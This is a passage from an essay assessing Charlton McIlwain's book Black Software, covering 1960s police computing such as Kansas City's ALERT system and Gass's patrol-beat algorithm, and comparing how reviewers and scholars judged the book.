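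These features helped officers find wanted people, but they could also bring others under suspicion. A man could come up in a search because his name sounded like someone else's or because he lived near a disturbance. If police had made more arrests in Black neighborhoods, more residents would be on file, and officers answering calls there would see warnings more often. The department required its data to be accurate because errors could lead to people losing their freedom, but an accurate record of an unfair arrest would still meet that requirement.

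Kalat also gives the clearest account of race affecting where Kansas City sent its patrols. Before Christmas in one of the following years, the department ran Operation Robbery Control, which used ALERT data to choose places for extra patrols and undercover officers. The extra police concentrated on predominantly Black neighborhoods. Robberies fell 27 percent from the year before, but there was no comparison area, so nobody can say how much of the drop was due to the patrols. In a controlled trial in 1972 and 1973, the department had doubled or tripled patrols in some areas and nearly ended them in others. It found no difference in serious crime or in how safe residents felt.

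### The police beat algorithm

In his 2022 essay, McIlwain traces modern police surveillance to what he calls the Police Beat Algorithm. Gass's *On the division of police districts into patrol beats* (1968) sets out the method, but its aim is narrower than McIlwain's description suggests. Gass wanted to draw beats, the areas covered by individual patrol units, so that each unit had about the same amount of work.

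His method starts from census tracts, the small areas for which the government publishes population figures. The workload of tract *j* is

c_j = Σ_p w_p I_pj

where I_pj is the number of incidents of type *p* recorded there and w_p is the weight for that type. Gass took his example weights from the International Association of Chiefs of Police. Each of seven serious crimes, from homicide to auto theft, counts 4, and other offenses count 3. A larceny therefore adds as much to the workload as a murder. Arrests have a weight of their own.

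If the city's total workload is C and it has *k* patrol units, an average beat has a workload of C/k. The computer chooses *k* tracts as centers and assigns every other tract to one of them. It keeps each beat's workload near the average and makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ_i Σ_j d_ij c_j x_ij

Here d_ij is the squared distance between tract *j* and center *i*, and x_ij is 1 if the tract belongs to that beat and 0 otherwise. Keeping the sum small produces compact beats. Gass borrowed the approach from researchers who had used it to draw election districts of equal population.

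Using police figures for 1966, he tried it on Cleveland, which had 205 tracts and 58 beats. He tested five measures of workload: serious crimes, population, area, crimes multiplied by population, and crimes multiplied by area. In one district, the nine existing beats had between 186 and 571 serious crimes each. When he balanced them by crime, the range narrowed to between 373 and 478.

Gass does not include race among his measures, and his method doesn't forecast crimes or identify suspects. It also doesn't decide how many cars to send to a call, though Akpan's account of ALERT II implies that it does. Gass lists the choice of which unit should respond as a separate problem. But the beats are smaller where police have recorded more crime, so patrol cars there are closer together. Past policing can therefore shape future policing. In an example with invented numbers, areas A and B have the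 same number of offenses and the same number of reports from residents, but A starts with three times as many patrol cars.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Offenses committed | 300 | 300 |
| Patrol cars this year | 9 | 3 |
| Offenses residents report | 60 | 60 |
| Offenses patrols find, at 20 per car | 180 | 60 |
| Offenses on record | 240 | 120 |
| Workload, at a weight of 4 | 960 | 480 |
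| Beats next year, at a workload of 120 each | 8 | 4 |

If each beat gets one car, area A gets twice as many cars as area B next year, although crime is equal in both. The gap shrinks because residents' reports make the two areas' records more similar. After another year the split would be about 7.3 to 4.7. If residents reported nothing, it would stay at 9 to 3.

The strength of the effect therefore depends on how much crime police discover for themselves. They discover few of the serious crimes that Gass counted in Cleveland. The Crime Commission estimated that an officer on patrol might come across a street robbery once in 14 years. The effect is stronger for arrests and for offenses such as drug possession, which police mostly find by looking. Reports can be skewed too, because victims who distrust the police may not call them. The commission found that burglaries were about three times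 as common as police records showed.

Gass planned to continue in Alexandria, Virginia, with quarterly figures on crime, welfare and health for every stretch of street. A police planner could choose which of these counted as workload, and Gass gave welfare cases as one example. Counting them would have sent more patrols to people because they were poor, which supports McIlwain's concern better than anything in the Cleveland trial.

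Kansas City's use of the method is less certain. Kalat says police there drew beats with it for the 1972–73 trial and used it in Operation Robbery Control. Criminal Legal News, summarizing McIlwain's 2022 essay, dates its use to 1968. Neither cites a police record. ALERT II offered "beat analysis", but a department could do that in many ways, and the Kansas City Police Department reported that it began computerized mapping only in 1975.

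### Were these the first uses of the computer?

McIlwain made his boldest claim in a 2021 interview with Nilay Patel of The Verge, *How Black communities shaped the internet*, saying that "the first uses of the computer were to essentially devastate Black people". Taken literally, this is wrong. The US Army built ENIAC, finished in 1945, to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The Census Bureau took delivery of a UNIVAC in 1951, and companies were running payrolls on computers by the mid-1950s. The Crime Commission itself listed air defense, airline reservations and corporate management as established uses, and complained that criminal justice had fallen behind these fields.

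Patel asked McIlwain whether he meant the 1960s and 1970s, and he said "Absolutely". The evidence supports the narrower claim that some of the first large computer systems American police used stored and circulated the results of unequal policing, at a time when many officials saw Black neighborhoods as a source of crime and disorder.

He also told Patel that everybody at the time was "very clear and explicit" that the threat was poor Black and brown people in the cities. The planners' stated aims were different. Kansas City wanted to prevent crime, protect its officers and speed up the courts. The Crime Commission called for an end to segregation in schools and housing as a way to prevent crime. McIlwain says Gass often mentioned planning for riots, but in the 1968 paper it appears once, in a list of things police departments have to plan for. Officials may have had motives they didn't write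 down, and a system can do great harm even if its designers weren't hostile. Apata's objection to the book is about the planners' motives.

The harm was foreseeable, though. Wilkins had described it, and the commissioners had warned that computers would remove the protection slow paper files had given people. McIlwain concedes that police officials probably did not foresee the harm, which would make them careless more than malicious.

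The Kansas City police were still replacing ALERT in 2010, according to their notice *KCPD moving to web-based criminal info system that will allow for e-ticketing*. Its influence on newer tools is hard to establish. The Mitchell Center, introducing a podcast interview with McIlwain, says that the work of the late 1960s laid the groundwork for CompStat, the crime-statistics system that New York's police adopted in the 1990s. Both used crime data to direct patrols, but that doesn't show that one grew out of the other. The Markup (2021), an investigative news outlet, notes that researchers found such "hot spot" policing reduced crime without necessarily moving it elsewhere, although a federal judge criticized the stop-and-frisk tactics that went with it. PredPol, a widely used program for predicting where crimes would occur, relied on police records as the older systems did, but it took its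 mathematics from a model of earthquake aftershocks, not from Gass.

### Facial recognition and the limits of better code

McIlwain told Patel that facial recognition was the "full fruition" of a wish he sees in the 1960s to identify likely criminals. The early databases held physical descriptions, and facial recognition adds an image. The Crime Commission expected that police might one day search the records of repeat offenders by personal appearance, which gives him some support. But looking up a man whose name an officer already has is very different from picking a stranger's face out of a crowd.

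He also recalled a report that New York's police had secretly shared video with IBM for five years so that the company could develop facial recognition based on skin color. He said he laughed when he read it because the relationship was 50 years old. He was probably thinking of a 2018 investigation by The Intercept, which found that IBM had used footage from the department's cameras to develop software for searching video by features such as skin tone. The software looked for people of a certain appearance but did not identify them, so it wasn't facial recognition. But it let officers filter a crowd by skin color, which makes it, if anything, a better example of what McIlwain fears.

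He also thinks police trust these systems too much. He told Patel that an officer in the mid-1960s would have said he knew his streets and didn't need a computer, whereas officers now trust a database over their own judgment. This makes older policing sound better than it was, as the killings in Kansas City three months before ALERT show. But recent evidence supports his point about overreliance. In January 2025 The Washington Post reported that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people based on facial recognition matches without any independent evidence against them.

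More accurate software would prevent some wrongful arrests. McIlwain doesn't deny this, but he thinks it would not solve the main problem. In his 2020 essay he argues that a society that defines Black people as the problem will aim its technology at them however well the technology works. Gass's method is a good test of this argument because its formula contains no racial term that a programmer could remove. The unfairness comes from the police records and from the decision to respond to them by sending patrol cars.

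McIlwain's remedy is to stop treating the people who suffer most from problems such as crime and disease as if they were the problem. He gives little detail on how a city would do this, though he told Patel that the country could have asked in the 1960s how computers might bring about economic equality. Alexandria could reasonably have started with Gass's files, which showed street by street where people were poor or ill, and used them to decide where to put clinics.

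## How did reviewers and scholars judge the book?

Nearly every reviewer of *Black Software* welcomed its account of the Vanguard. They disagreed about how well McIlwain argues, whether he explains harmful software correctly, and what he wants Black Americans to do about it. They rarely checked his facts, and some made mistakes of their own.

### Endorsements and an award entry

Some of the best-known praise for the book comes from endorsements rather than reviews. Lisa Nakamura, who studies race and digital media, and the sociologist Alondra Nelson endorsed it for the publisher. danah boyd of Microsoft Research called it "a poetic tour de force" in a blurb displayed by the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies, which McIlwain founded. Publishers collect such praise to sell books, often from people who know the author. boyd founded Data & Society, which hosted McIlwain's talk in the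 month of publication. Howard, who wrote an admiring piece for the Oxford Internet Institute, had watched McIlwain present his research over several years.

The center also quotes one line from each of two actual reviews. In *Technology and Culture*, a leading journal in the history of technology, Pavithra Suresh and Alexander Monea called the book "groundbreaking". Lilian Anekwe of *New Scientist* found it "utterly compelling", but square brackets in the quotation show that the center changed her plural to a singular, so she was evidently praising at least one other book in the same sentence. Readers can't tell from single lines chosen by McIlwain's own center whether the reviewers also had reservations.

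*Black Software* was entered for the 2020 Stone Book Award, a $25,000 prize from the Museum of African American History in Boston and Nantucket, but did not reach the short list. It is one of 54 titles in the MAAH Stone Book Award's *2020 full list of submissions* (2020), from which a jury picked nine for the short list. The award's online library labels those books "Shortlist" or "Finalist", and labels McIlwain's "2020 Submission". Jelani Favors won that year with a history of Black colleges.

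### A different history of the internet

Lori Emerson, who directs the Media Archaeology Lab at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave the book its fullest praise. She reviewed *Black Software* for the *Los Angeles Review of Books* in 2021, alongside a book on lesbian feminist newsletters and telephone hotlines and one on the first transatlantic telegraph cable. All three gave her examples of networks that worked differently from today's internet. She complains that histories of the internet nearly always go from the ARPANET of the late 1960s to the personal computer, then to the protocols that connect networks, and finally to the web. Emerson credits McIlwain with writing a separate history instead of just adding Black inventors to that sequence.

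Emerson blames the earlier silence on bias about who belongs in the record, and says that members of the Vanguard have no Wikipedia pages. That is too sweeping, since Farai Chideya, the journalist McIlwain featured, had one. But Emerson had reason to complain about institutions. The Computer History Museum didn't publish its oral histories of Kamal Al-Mansour and Derrick Brown until 2022, a year after her review.

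Historians of computing noticed the same gap. *Review of Black Software*, in *IEEE Annals of the History of Computing*, opens by remarking that accounts of the 1960s might mention antiwar students, or counterculture groups that used computers for their own purposes. In *The Velvet Light Trap*, a film and media journal, Dewitt King paired the book with André Brock's *Distributed Blackness*, a study of the later Black online culture that McIlwain wanted to explain.

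A review in the journal *Spectra*, *McIlwain, Charlton. (2019) Black Software* (2021), notes research on organizations from the NAACP to the FBI and CIA, but its abstract emphasizes how Black people used computers for their own liberation, which is the subject of only half the book. Brian Alleyne's review essay for *Computational Culture*, *Black Software Matters* (2021), lists both "algorithmic racism" and "personal computing" among its keywords, so Alleyne considered both halves.

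Reviewers rightly praised McIlwain's recovery of this history, but it also made them less careful with his numbers. David Rothman of TeleRead repeats the book's figures for 1995, 5.2 million Black and 40 million white owners of home computers, and calls the Black figure "not so bad". There were about 33 million Black and 218 million white Americans that year, so these figures would put ownership at 16 and 18 percent, which is almost equal. In 1997 the Census Bureau found that white households were more than twice as likely as Black households to have a computer, so the book's two figures probably don't count the same thing.

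In *Black Software pioneering book on the internet and racial justice* (TeleRead, 2020), Rothman agrees with McIlwain that the phrase "digital divide" hides early Black users, but says he will keep using it because it is a simple way to argue for better access and because minorities still lag in broadband. This is sensible because people can use the phrase to describe a real gap without denying that there were Black pioneers.

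### The writing and the argument

Gabriel Apata, an independent scholar who reviewed the book for the website of the journal *Theory, Culture & Society*, compares its narrative to literary fiction and its prose to poetry. Apata considers it serious research but finds "hardly rigorous arguments or close engagement with known scholarship". Rothman, by contrast, complains that it suits academics better than general readers. *Book* (2024), a short recommendation on a personal website, calls it "academic-lite".

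These complaints are compatible because McIlwain tells his story in scenes but packs it with names, organizations and documents. A casual reader can get lost, while a specialist still wants to see the argument. McIlwain chose narrative deliberately, saying in the 2023 interview that it had to take the leading role that data had played in his earlier work.

Telling the story through a few people's lives gave McIlwain little occasion to make the comparison with white founders that his argument about capital requires. Apata doesn't make this point. The scholarship he finds missing is mostly philosophy of technology, from Martin Heidegger to Bernard Stiegler, and he concedes that McIlwain "does not need" to address its wider concerns. Research on small business failure and on policing would have helped the book more.

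Rothman wants a faster, updated edition with a timeline, photographs, short profiles, and a chart of how the main Black figures dealt with one another. He would move some of the documentation to a free website. The chart could also help readers judge McIlwain's claim that the Vanguard prepared the way for Black Lives Matter. That claim depends on who knew whom, and a dated chart would show where the connections stop. Rothman also wishes the book had far more on smartphone video, which he thinks made Black Lives Matter a household name.

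The one factual error he notes is that the book calls an IBM employee a "religious nut" when she was actually a nun. He gives no source, but he knows William Murrell and may have heard this from him. Rothman also makes an error, naming Brown instead of David Ellington as co-founder of NetNoir. Apata makes a more serious one, dating the killing of Trayvon Martin to 2014 instead of 2012, which puts it after the Black Lives Matter hashtag that it helped to inspire.

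### Does a racist outcome need a racist designer?

Apata objects mainly to how McIlwain explains harm. He reads the book as tracing racist software to the intentions of racist engineers, and responds that technology often has effects its designers never wanted. Black engineers could accidentally write a program with racist results as easily as White engineers could. If so, hiring more Black programmers would help only a little, and Apata looks instead to legislation and to society as a whole.

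He cites *Race After Technology* (2019) by Ruha Benjamin, a professor of African American studies at Princeton. She has discussed an example of how this can happen. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a program that health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The program didn't use race, but it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white ones because it predicted how much each patient would cost, and the health system had spent less on Black patients with the same needs.

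Benjamin's view is closer to McIlwain's than Apata suggests. Commenting on that research in *Science*, she wrote that the intention to deepen inequality "was more explicit" in "a previous era" (quoted in the student newspaper Cooper Point Journal, 2019). She argued that inequality persists today because designers and buyers don't think carefully about systemic racism. She says much the same in Truthout's *Black communities are already living in a tech dystopia*, but adds that malicious intent is often "still in the mix".

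McIlwain also told Patel that technology companies now rush to protect themselves from bad publicity when their products hurt Black communities, whereas in the 1960s people openly named those communities as the threat. But his account of the 1960s is inconsistent. In the 2023 interview he said that people then "were not making connections at all" between computing and race, yet a few sentences later he called the plan to use computers on the "race problem" stark and explicit. He could reconcile the two statements by saying that engineers ignored race while officials had it in mind. The racial purpose would then not have come from the designers, which is close to Apata's argument.

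McIlwain is more careful in the book. In the extracts on Whiki, he accuses MIT of an "epic lack of concern", and he doesn't think police officials foresaw how their data would affect people. He also presents the view of Adam Clayton Powell Jr., the congressman from Harlem, that America's racial politics would determine the effects of automation, whatever the machines could do. These passages allow for harm without a hostile programmer. Apata's objection is strongest against McIlwain's boldest sentences, such as the one about computing built to keep Black America "docile".

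Apata's explanation fits Saul Gass's method for drawing police beats, which did not include race as a variable but could still send more patrols to areas where police had recorded more crime. It also fits most of ALERT II, because Kansas City's police wanted quicker access to records and the unfairness came mainly from whom they had already stopped and arrested.

McIlwain's explanation is better when someone deliberately chose race as a target or category. IBM's video search by skin tone is one such case because, whatever the motive, a developer had to decide to let users search that way. The Simulmatics interviews of 1967 may be another, if the media study was a pretext, as McIlwain believes.

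IBM's recruitment is harder to classify. McIlwain writes that the company "knew" its job descriptions would weed out many Black applicants, but he also grants that it needed scientists and engineers. An internal memo discussing the effect on Black applicants would settle the matter, but the job descriptions alone do not.

Apata and McIlwain are closer on what to do now. McIlwain, who was not replying to Apata, complained in 2023 that people expect to cure racism by tinkering with code. In his 2020 essay, McIlwain mixes the two explanations himself, writing that "we've designed" facial recognition to target suspects by skin color and that "we've devised" credit scores that disproportionately mark Black people as risks. The facial recognition example describes a design choice, but a credit score can disproportionately mark Black people as risks without anyone intending it.

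### Access, ownership and control

Jensine Raihan made the sharpest political criticism in *Science for the People*, a magazine for left-wing scientists and activists. In *We Need Community Control of Technology, Nothing Less*, she writes that McIlwain wants Black Americans to outrun white supremacy instead of overthrowing it. She thinks the book is largely about getting Black people into white middle-class society as entrepreneurs. She argues that as long as private owners control technology, it will serve those in power, however many Black engineers there are.

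The word "outrun" is weak evidence for this, because McIlwain uses it in a question about what technology can do and mostly expects the answer to be no.

Raihan is more convincing when she says that careers like Brown's and Murrell's were exceptional, since most Black households were still offline in 1997. But she also says these men had to overcome racism individually, which leaves out the help they got and gave. Brown studied at Clemson University in South Carolina. According to *Book*, which draws on McIlwain's first chapter, Clemson ran a workshop to attract high school students of color to engineering, and by the mid-1980s the university was producing a sizable share of the country's Black engineering graduates. Murrell used his database skills in Mel King's campaign for mayor of Boston.

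She also accuses McIlwain of ignoring exploited workers. That is too strong, because the book includes Roy Wilkins's fear that computers would leave most Black workers unemployed, and warnings about automation from Martin Luther King and the labor leader A. Philip Randolph. But those passages are about workers whom machines would replace, so her complaint still applies to the people whose labor made the machines possible.

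Her best example is the Black Panther Party's 1972 revision of its ten-point program, which added a demand for "people's community control of modern technology" to the tenth point. Raihan says McIlwain discusses the Panthers but leaves this out. Huey Newton, who co-founded the party, argued that slaves and wage workers had created the wealth behind modern technology, so the people were entitled to what it produced. The omission matters because the Panthers were asking who should own the machines, while Wilkins worried about jobs and about data that would make Black people look criminal. McIlwain has said he left out much of what civil rights leaders thought about technology and later went back to it, but he didn't mention the Panthers.

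McIlwain's own treatment of making money is mixed. He quotes Timothy Jenkins, the publisher of *American Visions*, who wrote in 1994 that Black Americans had been victims of farm machinery and left out of the Industrial Revolution, and must not miss the information superhighway. Raihan reads this as a wish to profit from the existing system, and McIlwain doesn't seem to object to it. But he also admires Anita Brown for putting networks ahead of making money, while giving corporations a place in her revolution in the same sentence.

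AfroNet comes closer to what Raihan wants, but she doesn't discuss it. Volunteers ran it, no company owned the network, and its operators turned CompuServe down. The community still didn't fully control it, since each operator owned a machine and made the rules for it. Emerson sees the value of this example but wrongly extends it to NetNoir. She quotes Ellington on inclusion as if he too were offering an alternative to profit, but he was describing a business model, and AOL owned part of his company.

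McIlwain has said much more about ownership in interviews, without referring to Raihan. He told Patel that platforms profit from Black culture and exploit the people who produce it. He thinks those people should receive a share of the value or of the company. He also wants platforms that Black people own. He said organizers can't rely on Twitter because its owners may remove the features they use and police may watch them there. For now, he advises people to get what they can from existing platforms while working toward their own.

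McIlwain cares about ownership as well as access, but he and Raihan mean different things by ownership. McIlwain expects Black-owned platforms to need an "outsize level of capital and investment", and he told Marketplace that the founders of the 1990s had hoped their businesses would benefit whole communities. Raihan would answer that investors want a return and that owners can sell, as NetNoir's founders did. A Black owner might treat Black users better than Twitter has, but the users would still depend on that owner's decisions.

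Raihan doesn't say who would pay for a platform under community control or settle disputes on it, and McIlwain doesn't say what would stop investors in a Black-owned platform from making the same demands as other investors. They differ on why investors pass over Black founders. Raihan mainly blames racism and private ownership, whereas McIlwain told Patel that hostile people exist but that "laziness" was a larger part of the problem, because investors keep returning to the people they already know.

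### Later research and teaching

Reviewers mostly praised the first half of the book, but writers and teachers have often made more use of the second. Meredith Broussard, for example, draws on McIlwain's portrait of IBM's Thomas Watson Jr. in *More than a Glitch*. McIlwain also used her word "techno-chauvinism", the belief that a technological solution is better simply because it is technological, to explain why police trust databases too much.

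Whitney Trettien, a literary scholar who keeps the notebook Whiki, copied out long passages on MIT, IBM, Simulmatics and ALERT II, and some on the Vanguard, but none on AfroNet. A website of teaching resources reproduces McIlwain's 2020 essay, which covers Simulmatics and police databases but doesn't mention the Vanguard. Students who know only the essay won't learn what Black people built, because it covers how institutions used computers against them.

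Other scholars are working on similar questions without necessarily building on McIlwain's history. In *Voluptuous Disintegration*, an essay in *Digital Humanities Quarterly*, Romi Ron Morrison argues that universities and technology companies have absorbed their critics by turning calls for fundamental change into specialties such as ethics and governance. Morrison proposes "Black Computational Thought" in response. The project is more theoretical than McIlwain's, but both scholars doubt that a fairer algorithm is enough.

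Emerson has continued to ask what other networks might make possible, the question she brought to *Black Software* in 2021. Her *How to Activate the Potential of Imaginary Networks* (2025) looks for models of future networks beyond the internet. She first tries media archaeology, the study of old media as a source of ideas for new ones, but finds that it can only partly make sense of networks that people only imagined. She therefore also draws on the anticolonial thinker Frantz Fanon and the Italian Marxist Franco Berardi. McIlwain's history can help such a project more practically, because AfroNet actually ran and its records show what it took to keep it going.
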